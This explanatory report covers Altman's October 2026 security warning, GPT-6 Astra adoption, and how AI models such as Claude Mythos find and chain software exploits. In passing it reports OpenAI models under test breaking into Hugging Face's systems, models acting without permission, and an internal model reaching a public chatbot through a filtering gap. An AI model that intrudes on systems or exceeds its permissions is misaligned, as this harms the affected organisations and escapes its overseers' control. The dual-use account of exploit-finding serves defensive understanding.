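# Sam Altman's October 2026 call for companies to focus on AI security as GPT-6 adoption grew

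## What Altman told companies in October 2026

On 27 October 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, urged companies to focus on the security threat that AI brings. He was speaking as a guest at Oracle AI World, a conference in Las Vegas held by the business-software company Oracle. He said AI models now find so many flaws that fixing them one at a time may not be enough. He also said that adoption of GPT-6, the model OpenAI began releasing in early September, had been stronger than for any of its predecessors.

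Altman spoke during a keynote by Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives. The keynote was titled "Now that AI works, what are we going to do with it?", according to *OpenAI, Oracle, hand AI keys to the business* (Goldstuck, 2026), a report from Las Vegas. Magouyrk was calmer about the flaws than Altman was, and their companies do a great deal of business with each other.

### OpenAI and Oracle

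Larry Ellison founded Oracle in 1977 to make databases, which companies use to keep records such as orders, wages and customer accounts. Oracle later moved into cloud computing, which means renting out computers over the internet, and then into AI (Techgoondu, 2025). Magouyrk heads the cloud business, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, according to Oracle, and has been co-chief executive with Mike Sicilia since September 2025.

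OpenAI needs vast computing capacity to train and run large models, and it rents some of it from Oracle. Tech Observer lists OpenAI among the partners in Oracle's multibillion-dollar infrastructure deals. Those deals pay off for Oracle only if OpenAI can find the money. In February 2026 Oracle took the unusual step for a supplier of saying publicly that it was "highly confident" its customer could find the money and pay what it had promised. Oracle's shares fell, Fortune reported.

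Oracle also sells OpenAI's products. Its cloud customers can use OpenAI's models and Codex, OpenAI's system for writing code, and pay from their existing cloud budgets, according to the news aggregator AIToolly (2026). The partnership expanded at the October conference. Goldstuck lists four new products from it: a package of AI tools for small businesses, App Composer, Oracle AI Workspace and AI Security Mesh. So Altman gave his warning alongside a business partner, at a launch that included a security product.

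### The vocabulary of security flaws

Altman's argument uses a few technical terms, most of which can be illustrated with a front door. Suppose someone can open the locked door of a block of flats by sliding a strip of plastic past the latch. The gap beside the latch is a *vulnerability*, or security flaw, which is a mistake that lets a person do what the lock should prevent. A strip cut to the right shape, together with the skill to use it, is an *exploit*, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw.

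Once the lockmaker learns of the gap, it can design a small metal plate, the *patch*, to cover it. The plate protects a door only once the owner screws it on. A door without a plate is as easy to open as before, and may be easier, because burglars can tell from the plate where the gap is. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, so even the most careful owner has no plate to fit.

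A company's payroll system may contain code from dozens of outside libraries, tools and suppliers, some of which include code from others in turn. Together these make up its *software supply chain*. When one component has a flaw, every system that contains it needs attention, and many companies will not know that theirs is affected.

An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools and accounts. It can open files, send messages, run programs and pay invoices. An agent can check computer systems for security weaknesses, but it can also break into them or leak the credentials it uses.

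### Altman's claims

*AI安全威脅受關注 OpenAI奧特曼籲企業防範 GPT-6採用率飆新高* (2026), a digest of foreign press reports by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, says Altman argued that because AI systems are spreading through the world, companies' most important near-term task is to understand and reduce the security risks they bring. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman urges companies to focus on AI security threat* (Nagraj, 2026), published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, reports the point more mildly, saying it was "key for companies to mitigate against the threats posed by AI". Only the Taiwanese version ranks security above companies' other near-term tasks.

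Altman then said that the number of vulnerabilities AI systems were finding had shocked him. His reaction carries some weight because the head of OpenAI sees results from models before the public does. But it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities there were or how serious they were, and many trivial flaws would matter less than a few serious ones.

Altman said that getting ahead of the problem will take an enormous effort. Defenders need to remove the dangerous flaws, though not every flaw, before an attacker finds and uses them. Attackers can use the same kind of model as defenders.

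Altman's most consequential claim was that companies may need new approaches to security, because patching each hole in turn along the whole supply chain may not be enough. EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI May Find Hardware Bugs, and Patching May Not Suffice* reported on 25 October that he had been blunter at Stanford shortly before, saying he no longer expected anyone to be able "to just patch all the bugs". If he is right, the standard advice to keep software up to date is still sound but no longer sufficient.

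Altman was cheerful about GPT-6. The National quotes the phrase "strongest adoption by far", in comparison with OpenAI's other models. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported at the launch that the model, GPT-6 Astra, went first to business customers of OpenAI's security programme. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* said that users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan had to wait. "Adoption" could mean the number of customers, how quickly they signed up or how much work they give the model.

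The reports also differ over what had surprised him. 商傳媒 reported that the pace of AI adoption was among his biggest surprises of the year. Goldstuck, who quotes him at length, reports that he said this of "the rate of change" and then gave examples of what the models could do. Altman said that four years earlier OpenAI's models could not do grade-school maths, and now they were "knocking down the hardest unproven maths problems we know of". He said the last six months had felt fast even by that standard. Goldstuck's version fits the security warning better than a remark about adoption would, because a model that can work through a hard proof can also search a long program for a single faulty line.

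### Magouyrk's answer

Magouyrk replied that AI was helping people discover security problems that had built up over the past 50 years, not creating them, and that he was glad to have them found sooner.

OpenAI agrees with Magouyrk that the flaws are old. In *The Defender's Window*, a post published in September, OpenAI president Greg Brockman writes of "longstanding security gaps", including bugs deep in human-written software and forgotten access permissions. But Brockman adds that AI makes such gaps easier to find *and exploit*, which makes Magouyrk's answer seem incomplete. A flaw becomes dangerous only when someone finds it, and whether the discovery is good news depends on who finds it and how quickly the fix reaches the people who need it.

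Oracle's own practice illustrates both halves of this. The company uses AI, including the most advanced models, to look for flaws in its products, and has begun to issue security patches monthly, as Oracle explains on its blog. In the cloud environments that Oracle manages, the patches go in automatically. Customers who run Oracle's software on their own machines have to install them, and have to be on a version that Oracle still supports. For these customers, faster discovery means more work, sooner. (The blog suggests moving to Oracle's cloud, which would indeed help, and which Oracle would like them to do anyway.)

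"AI only reveals" is a claim about old software, but AI also writes new code. Goldstuck reports a figure from the keynote that AI now writes more than 70% of Oracle's software. Any flaws in that code are not half a century old. The code may well be safer than what people wrote before, since a model can check its work as it goes, but we can't tell from the percentage alone.

The picture of AI as an inspector also doesn't cover the incident that formed the background to the whole conversation. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The weaknesses may already have been there, but the models were a new kind of intruder. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Brockman called the attack "indicative of the times we are in".

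Some critics would put more of the blame on the AI companies. When Altman and others appealed in late August for a public effort against AI hacking, AppleInsider's *Sam Altman needs to put up or shut up about AI hacking* (2026) called this "tone-deaf" because it came from the companies that had made such hacking possible. Magouyrk's reply does not really answer this complaint, because even if every flaw existed before 2026, whoever builds and sells a tool for finding them could still owe something to the people the tool exposes.

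### Two things called AI security

Altman's warning combines two jobs that companies usually give to different people. One is defending against criminals or hostile states that use AI in their attacks. The other is securing the AI that the company uses, including its chatbots, coding assistants, and agents with their access keys.

Altman's reasoning covers risks from both a company's own AI and outside attackers. As AI spreads through business, every new agent is one more thing with access to accounts and data. Models also find flaws in shocking numbers, which is a reason to worry about outside attackers even at a firm that has never bought an AI product. A company that addresses only one of these risks could still be open to the other. For example, it might patch every server within a day and still have an agent that will email the customer list to anyone who asks in the right way.

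In an April report on meetings about AI security standards, Fortune (2026) made a similar distinction between how well an AI system performs security tasks and how secure the system itself is. A model can be very good at finding vulnerabilities in other people's programs and still be easy to trick. In 2019, the security specialist Gary McGraw predicted that protecting machine-learning systems would become one of the "defining cybersecurity struggles" of the coming decade. Apostol Vassilev, who supervises research on AI security at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told Fortune that no finite set of guardrails holds against every hostile prompt. His point resembles Altman's doubt about patching, since a developer can keep blocking tricks that make a model misbehave without ever blocking them all.

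Companies tend to control their own AI with measures that resemble ordinary office rules more than patching. *החזון של אורקל* (אור–אל, 2026), a report from the same conference, gives an example from Fusion Claw, Oracle's system for running business agents. If an employee may approve payments of up to $100,000, an agent working on that employee's behalf must keep to the same limit and is supposed to stop and ask a person before exceeding it. *Oracle CISO puts humans at the center of AI security governance* (Gayton, 2026) reports that the company's chief information security officer also emphasizes human oversight and basic controls. These measures would not stop an outsider from exploiting a zero-day vulnerability.

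### The warnings of September and early October

Altman had been warning about AI risks for months. In January, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Warns of Rising Cyber Risks from AI Agents* (McCann, 2026) quoted him as saying that models were "beginning to find critical vulnerabilities". By the autumn, his warnings covered much more than software flaws.

At a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina, just before the release of Astra, Altman told Axios (2026) that models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He suspected that progress on safety and alignment (getting models to do what people intend) would set OpenAI's pace from then on. But he also said things had "gone quite well so far", and on stage he described OpenAI as "pragmatic centrists", neither blind optimists nor doomsayers. In Fortune's 15 September interview, *Sam Altman on the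 burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he again said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

The same day, he spoke at Dreamforce, the conference of the software company Salesforce, and made his most widely repeated remark. *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026) explains that he was endorsing the fear that a few AI companies could gain too much power over the economy and over what people believe. Headlines tend to leave out this context, and the remark was not about hackers. He named "a loss of control accident" as the other great challenge and called the Hugging Face break-in the worst accident OpenAI had seen. About a week later, he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and asked for global standards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells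 UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

On 6 October, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported Altman's statement that OpenAI would disclose more incidents in which its models had acted without permission, though none as severe as those already public. Two days earlier, Politico had published an interview in which he discussed the limits of what he would do for safety. *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) contrasts his position with that of Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic. Altman agreed with Amodei that AI needs regulation and that the industry should cooperate on slowing the most advanced models. He also wanted strong action against "really catastrophic risks". But he would refuse a bargain that promised no major hacks and no scams if it meant keeping the technology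 from most people, because he expected them to do far more good with it than harm.

That position does not contradict what he had told the Security Council, provided one can tell in advance which events would be catastrophes and which would only be bad. An engineered epidemic is clearly a catastrophe and a break-in at a retailer is not, but an attack that shuts a region's hospitals for a week is harder to classify. His position also explains why he made a request of the audience in Las Vegas. If wide access to strong models is worth some successful attacks, someone will suffer them, and many of the likelier targets are companies like the ones Oracle had invited.

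## How fast companies took up GPT-6

"Strongest adoption by far", the phrase Nagraj reports, compares GPT-6 only with earlier OpenAI models. It could be true even if a rival's model were spreading faster, or if most companies still used no AI. The reports of the keynote give no number for the claim. Testing it requires working out what Altman could have been counting and comparing that with other people's counts.

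### The release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026, a little over a year after the first GPT-5 models. Selected customers of Daybreak, its security programme, got access that day. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported on 4 September that it was reaching Business customers and Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got it later. Free users and those on the cheapest paid plan did not get access at first. Altman told those waiting, "I know it is frustrating", in a post quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat.

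OpenAI staggered the start partly out of caution, because Astra was its first model to reach the company's Critical level of cyber ability. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the limited release would also let the company add computing power, because Astra is "a very large model". Early uptake therefore depended partly on how fast OpenAI gave people access.

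Goldstuck's account of the keynote wrongly puts the launch in August, perhaps because OpenAI was already talking about Astra that month. Altman spoke 54 days after the release, so the adoption he described had happened in less than eight weeks.

Developers who build Astra into their own software pay by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page lists a price of $10 per million tokens the model reads and $50 per million it writes. At those rates, a company would pay $2.50 to have it read 200,000 tokens of contracts and write a 10,000-token summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists half the price for jobs that can wait and double for the faster mode. ChatGPT subscribers pay nothing extra until they use up their plan's allowance.

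The price still deterred some people. A week after the launch, Martindale (2026) judged in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* that cost and access remained the biggest influences on how widely people would use the model, and that cheaper, "intelligent-enough" alternatives were booming.

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers only. The next day, EconoTimes' *Codex Usage Records Surface ‘gpt-6.2-astra’ Identifier* (2026) reported that the name of an unannounced model had appeared in records from OpenAI's coding system. OpenAI released that model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of the month, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models. Altman's claim in Las Vegas was about the original Astra.

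### What OpenAI has counted

Adoption can look high or low depending on whether it is measured by speed of uptake, number of customers or amount of work. For example, a thousand firms might try Astra in its first week and then go back to something cheaper, while one bank might use it for most of a department's work but count as only one customer.

Goldstuck's paraphrase, that GPT-6 had produced OpenAI's strongest adoption yet "for a new model", suggests that Altman meant speed. OpenAI's launch page has no figure for this. Neither does OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* post for businesses, published the following week, which describes customers using the model to get more out of their chips, find discrepancies in financial statements and make slide decks. (The post does include an audience figure for a video about Astra: more than 550,000 views in four days.)

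A record for speed also gets easier to set with each release as OpenAI's customer base grows. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at its developer conference in October 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the company had confirmed one billion active users across all its products by July 2026. The two measures differ slightly, but the growth is clear enough. If one customer in ten tries each new model in its first month, the newest model will usually hold the record. "By far" implies a larger margin than this growth would produce, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much larger without the figures.

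As a rough baseline, OpenAI had more than one million business customers before GPT-6, according to the blog of the software vendor Panto. OpenAI's launch material has no matching count for Astra, and a good one would be hard to make. Access was off by default at launch in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, so a company with thousands of licences had no Astra users until an administrator switched it on. Other companies could end up using Astra without choosing it or dealing with OpenAI. For example, Cognition said it was building Astra into its coding agent, Devin, on launch day.

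Altman explained the uptake mostly by the amount of work people could do with GPT-6, saying they could get "substantial pieces of work done at a rate that they never could before". OpenAI had previously reported that developers were putting 6 billion tokens a minute through its models in October 2025, and Panto gives a later figure of 15 billion. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) reported in June that knowledge workers made up a fifth of Codex users, and that OpenAI had released the numbers to win back attention from Anthropic.

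All of those figures predate Astra, and neither the launch page nor the business post has comparable figures for the new model. Token counts would also be a poor measure of adoption. The newsletter Latent Space reports that Artificial Analysis found Astra 70% more token-efficient than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding work. If a job that used to take three million tokens now takes one million, a company could give the model twice as many jobs and still use a third fewer tokens. The number of completed tasks would be a better measure if OpenAI published it.

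None of this compares OpenAI with its rivals. In OpenAI's own launch table, Astra scores 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7, but Astra scores higher on many tests of professional work and coding.

### Other measures of uptake

Revenue would be an imperfect check on Altman's claim. Panto puts OpenAI's revenue at $2 billion a month, but that figure also predates GPT-6, and later figures could miss much of the adoption. A company could move all its staff from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra within their existing allowance and pay OpenAI nothing more, and a developer whose jobs needed fewer tokens might pay less. Revenue would be a better measure of whether Astra had brought in many new customers or led existing ones to spend much more.

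It-daily's *Growing resistance* puts the share of US adults who use AI chatbots at around 49%. That figure covers chatbots in general and doesn't measure how many companies use GPT-6.

Oracle's numbers are much more dramatic. Cormac Watters, its head of applications for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told אור–אל that about 25% of customers of Fusion, Oracle's business software suite, were using AI tools a year ago and about 80% are now. These customers already buy software from a company that also wants to sell them AI, so they should be well ahead of the average firm. A customer with 10,000 staff might also count as a user when only a few dozen of them try a tool, and the tool need not run on GPT-6.

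The keynote's figure for the share of Oracle's own software written by AI comes closer to measuring work, but it covers only one company, a technology company with strong reasons to adopt AI early and enthusiastically.

### Altman's view in August

In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "the economy just has so much inertia", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*. He had expected the software business to open up to new competitors soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. Altman said he was grateful for this because it would make the transition smoother, but he concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

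Altman partly blamed the industry's products. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports his view that the technical pieces exist but nobody has yet combined them into something that changes how people use computers. He used himself as an example, saying that he has Codex but still scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open.

By late October the rate of change had become one of Altman's biggest surprises of the year. On 1 December he again spoke at a business partner's event, this time a conference held by Amazon's cloud division, which also sells access to Astra. Moore (2026) took the headline *The rate of change has really been astonishing* from what Altman told that audience.

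Altman's August and October positions conflict less than they seem to, because in August he was talking about habits and purchasing, and in October, at least in the words Goldstuck quotes, mainly about what the models could do. A model can improve within weeks, before a large company has decided which department should pay for it.

Strong uptake of GPT-6 is also compatible with inertia. Customers can move from one OpenAI model to the next without a new supplier or application, and many subscribers pay nothing extra. If people "keep buying from the same company", as Altman put it, then OpenAI's existing customers will mostly keep buying from OpenAI. They can all switch to Astra in a month without changing much about how they run their businesses.

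### Why wider use raises the security stakes

Astra may reduce some of that inertia, because it can operate the applications that employees already have. OpenAI tells businesses that this works even with applications that have no programming interface, and that they can therefore start on the first day with little preparation or engineering. In the past, that preparation was slow and expensive, but it was often when someone asked which records the new system could read and who would answer for its mistakes. OpenAI provides controls that let administrators, for example, limit Astra to approved websites and applications or restrict what it uploads, but someone at each company still has to decide on the limits.

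That is harder when nobody has a full list of what is running. Watters told אור–אל that banks and governments are now the most advanced users of AI, because regulated organisations tend to introduce it centrally. Retailers and manufacturers often run many projects at once, which are not always part of one central system.

More use also means more accidents, unless the models improve at least as fast as their workload grows. OpenAI tests how often a model causes harm while operating a computer, for example by deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely. Astra produced unintended outcomes in 2.4% of these cases, against 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, companies that gave Astra nine times as many tasks of this kind would have roughly as many accidents as before. OpenAI chose the cases to provoke mistakes, so the rate in ordinary office work should be much lower, but accidents would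 still increase in proportion to the number of tasks.

Companies that rely on the same model share its weaknesses. Wording that gets past Astra's safeguards at one firm may well work at thousands of others, so each new customer gives attackers more reason to look for it.

Wider use can also help defenders. The standard version of Astra will review a company's code for flaws and help patch them, but it refuses more advanced security work. On launch day, Altman told Bloomberg TV that rapid defence with tools like Astra was the only way he could see for society to protect itself against the coming attacks. If he is right, firms that have not adopted AI may be most at risk, since attackers can target them anyway.

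## How AI models find security flaws

Altman was shocked by how many flaws AI systems were finding. A model looks for flaws much as a human expert does. It reads code, guesses where a programmer took something for granted, and tries to make the program misbehave. But it works faster, and a company can run hundreds of copies at once. One of the most detailed public descriptions of this process comes from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, whose researchers spent several weeks in early 2026 using a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search widely used software for flaws.

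### From reading code to writing a report

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code, the text its programmers wrote, into a sealed-off environment with no internet connection. They then gave Mythos a paragraph of instructions that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program" and left it to work.

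The model starts by reading the code and proposing places where an assumption might fail. It found one in FFmpeg, free software that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg divides each picture into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice". This is harmless for ordinary video, which has only a handful of slices per picture. But in a picture made with 65,536 slices, a real slice is numbered 65,535, and the program writes data where it shouldn't.

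The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Every human reviewer and fuzzer since then had missed it. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program millions of random files and watches for crashes. Random files rarely contain a picture odd enough to trigger the flaw, but a reader of the code can notice that the slice counter may exceed the table's limit.

The model then runs the program to test whether the suspected flaw is real. If it isn't, the model reads more of the code and tries again, sometimes adding lines to show what the program is doing. If the flaw is real, the model works out steps that reproduce it so that others can check it.

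Reproducing the fault is most convincing for memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. A standard tool, AddressSanitizer, detects these errors reliably, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues concentrated on them. When Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, all 112 were real. Other flaws are harder to confirm. If a payroll system shows an employee a colleague's salary, nothing crashes, and only someone who knows the company's rules can tell that something is wrong.

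Finally, the model judges how serious the flaw is and writes a report. Anthropic then gives the report to a fresh copy of Mythos and asks whether the flaw is "real and interesting". This filters out flaws that are real but would affect almost nobody.

People choose which programs to search, build and pay for the test environment, and check the results. Anthropic's staff sort the findings and send the most serious to outside security professionals, who verify them before the program's maintainers hear of them. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), its June announcement of a scheme run with the security firm Trail of Bits, OpenAI promised that security engineers would review findings first. The maintainers still have to accept the report and release a patch, and most of the delay comes after the search.

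The search needs little human skill. Mythos found almost all of the flaws without help after the first instruction. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and they had a working exploit by morning.

### Many agents at once

A human team has to choose which parts of a large program to read. With enough agents, a company can read nearly all of it, but a thousand agents with identical instructions would keep finding the same obvious flaws. Anthropic therefore gives each agent a different file to start from. Mythos first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A list of fixed values gets a 1, while a file that handles raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5. The agents start with the files rated 5 and work down.

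Carlini and colleagues ran this process about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answered an ordinary network connection. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Each finding cost a few hundred dollars on average, not counting the cost of checking it.

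The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that Athena, a coalition led by the software-security company Chainguard, confirmed over a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour Mythos run. Most of them would let an attacker run commands on a machine without logging in. Repairing them all could easily take a small group of volunteers several weeks.

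Money matters more when a search uses many agents. A team that can afford ten times as many runs can search more files and search the difficult ones repeatedly. This helps a large software company check its own products, but it also helps a well-funded attacker, who needs only one good result.

### Claude Mythos in spring 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first released it only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

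Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The Hacker News (2026) cites a 29-year-old flaw in Squid, a program that relays web traffic, as an example of what models can find. But age is weaker evidence of skill than it may seem, since an old flaw may have been hard to see or few people may have looked for it. Finding the FFmpeg flaw is more impressive, because researchers have written papers on how to test programs of that kind.

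Mythos stood out most for its ability to exploit flaws after finding them. Carlini and colleagues used it to repeat an earlier experiment in which Opus 4.6, a model one generation older, had tried to write exploits for flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the language behind interactive web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. These figures count successful attempts rather than separate flaws, and Mozilla had already patched the flaws.

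A wider test gave a similar result. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, once at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters a program. It grades the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5). Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused one tier 3 crash and none higher. Mythos caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten fully patched targets (tier 5).

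In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (May 2026) explained why this worried Anthropic more than the number of flaws. Modern software has several layers of defence, and a single flaw often gets an attacker past only one of them. They wrote that Mythos could turn flaws into building blocks and combine these into "complete end-to-end attack chains". One of its browser exploits combined four vulnerabilities.

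Mythos could not turn every flaw it found into a working exploit. It failed with one in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual computers apart. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would also be hard to exploit.

Anthropic did not specifically train Mythos to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, any company that makes a model good enough at programming will also make it good at finding security flaws, even without intending to.

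### The PHP flaws

On 21 October, six days before Altman spoke in Las Vegas, the maintainers of the programming language PHP released patches for two critical flaws. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that nearly 70% of websites run on PHP. The flaws would let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. They were in PHP itself, so a website could be at risk even if its own code had no mistakes.

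OpenAI says that Calif, a security research firm, found one of the two PHP flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra. The cloud-security company Wiz independently found both, according to OpenAI's October post *Patch the Planet*. Coverage often credited OpenAI's model with more than OpenAI claimed. In late October, EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026) said that AI-assisted research had helped identify two flaws. Four days later, EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) reported OpenAI's narrower claim. Both articles could be correct, because Wiz also credits AI with the discovery in the full title of its post.

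Reports also disagree about the age of the flaws. Sabin writes that they had existed for decades. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues at Wiz (2026) say in *PHP2Shell* that at least one of them affects every PHP version released in the last decade. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers until researchers using AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks. The two years may refer to how long people had known of the bug, not how long it had been in the code.

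If so, the AI's main achievement was to show what an attacker could do with a fault that people had already seen. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) similarly reports Wiz's view that leading AI models had substantially lowered the barrier to turning an old bug into a working exploit. Sabin quotes Wiz as calling the work "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". A maintainer who cannot think of a way to abuse a strange fault may reasonably leave it for later, but that decision is riskier when anyone with a good model can keep trying for two weeks.

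Experts cited by EconoTimes stressed the role of human judgement. Calif's researchers used the model, and PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes, so it would be misleading to say that an AI found and fixed the flaws by itself.

Tzadik and colleagues at Wiz rank the flaws among the most severe in PHP's history and arguably in all software. OpenAI called them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory", according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. Wiz sells security services and OpenAI sells the model, so both gain from a dramatic account. But organizations without that interest also treated the flaws as serious. Governments from the United States to Japan told companies to patch or consider taking their sites down, and Wikipedia took some services offline until it could patch.

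GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not OpenAI's strongest model, helped find a flaw affecting much of the web. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber ability as High, one level below Critical, and describes it as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

### The Brotli flaw

Another patch released on 21 October fixed a flaw in Brotli, Google's method for compressing web pages so that they load faster. Many programs include Google's decoder, which unpacks the compressed data. BagheeraAltered (2026) explains in *Brotli’s “harmless” bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet* that the decoder could treat damaged data as data that had not finished arriving. An attacker could use this to make the decoder write outside its own memory and, in the worst case, could then run commands on the machine.

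On 20 September, a gap in OpenAI's network filtering let an internal model reach a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models while it tested its security, and found the Brotli flaw during that review, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Review Finds Brotli Flaw With CVSS v4.0 Score of 9.2* (2026). The project behind Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, credits OpenAI's flaw-finding tool, Codex Security, with the report.

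But a change to Brotli's code had already fixed the problem in February. BagheeraAltered and OpenNET's *Критическая уязвимость в декодировщике Brotli* (2026), a Russian technology report, both say that OpenAI found the bug then. Nobody marked the change as a security fix, so the many projects with their own copies of the decoder had no particular reason to adopt it quickly.

The flaw's seriousness was still hard to judge in October. OpenNET reports that a researcher's first exploit ran commands only on non-standard versions of the software, while standard versions just crashed. The security company Imperva later recorded an attack on a standard version of Node.js. A company that had read only the early results might have given the patch a low priority.

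### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide which models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level of cyber ability:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels and build working exploits for them, in many well-defended and important real-world systems, without human intervention.
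- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

A model needs to meet only one of these conditions. In August, OpenAI said that its early tests of Astra could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, two days before the release, the company announced that Astra had reached that level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. A model may have read about such vulnerabilities during training, so OpenAI built a newer version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, and used them in an exploit, although the test did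 not require it to find new flaws.

Both versions of ExploitBench start from known flaws, so a perfect score does not show that a model meets either condition. OpenAI's better evidence comes from expert-led assessments. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and linked them so that just opening a file in the browser let it run commands on the computer. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

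These results fit the zero-day condition fairly well, but the definition requires "many" systems, and OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system. It does not name them or say how many attempts Astra needed or how much the experts steered it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra needs "the right tools and access" to work at this level. The published test results also come from a version for approved defenders, not the one ordinary customers get.

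OpenAI itself decided that its model had reached the threshold. The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of the release while it strengthened its safeguards, but such a rating is also good publicity for anyone selling a powerful model. The two zero-days should eventually provide a small outside check, since OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can judge whether they are real.

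### Outside tests and cheaper models

In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and judged them comparable at finding vulnerabilities, according to Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The post appeared on 13 May, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and withheld it from general release. GPT-5.5 was already available to the public, so any lead Anthropic had in finding flaws was short.

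Sceptics argue that such searches never needed a leading model. The same post on Schneier's blog links to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model, which it describes as "just as good". The user has to provide more scaffolding, which is the instructions and surrounding software that tell a model which files to read, what to test and when to try again. Much of the ability to find flaws may therefore come from the scaffolding rather than the model.

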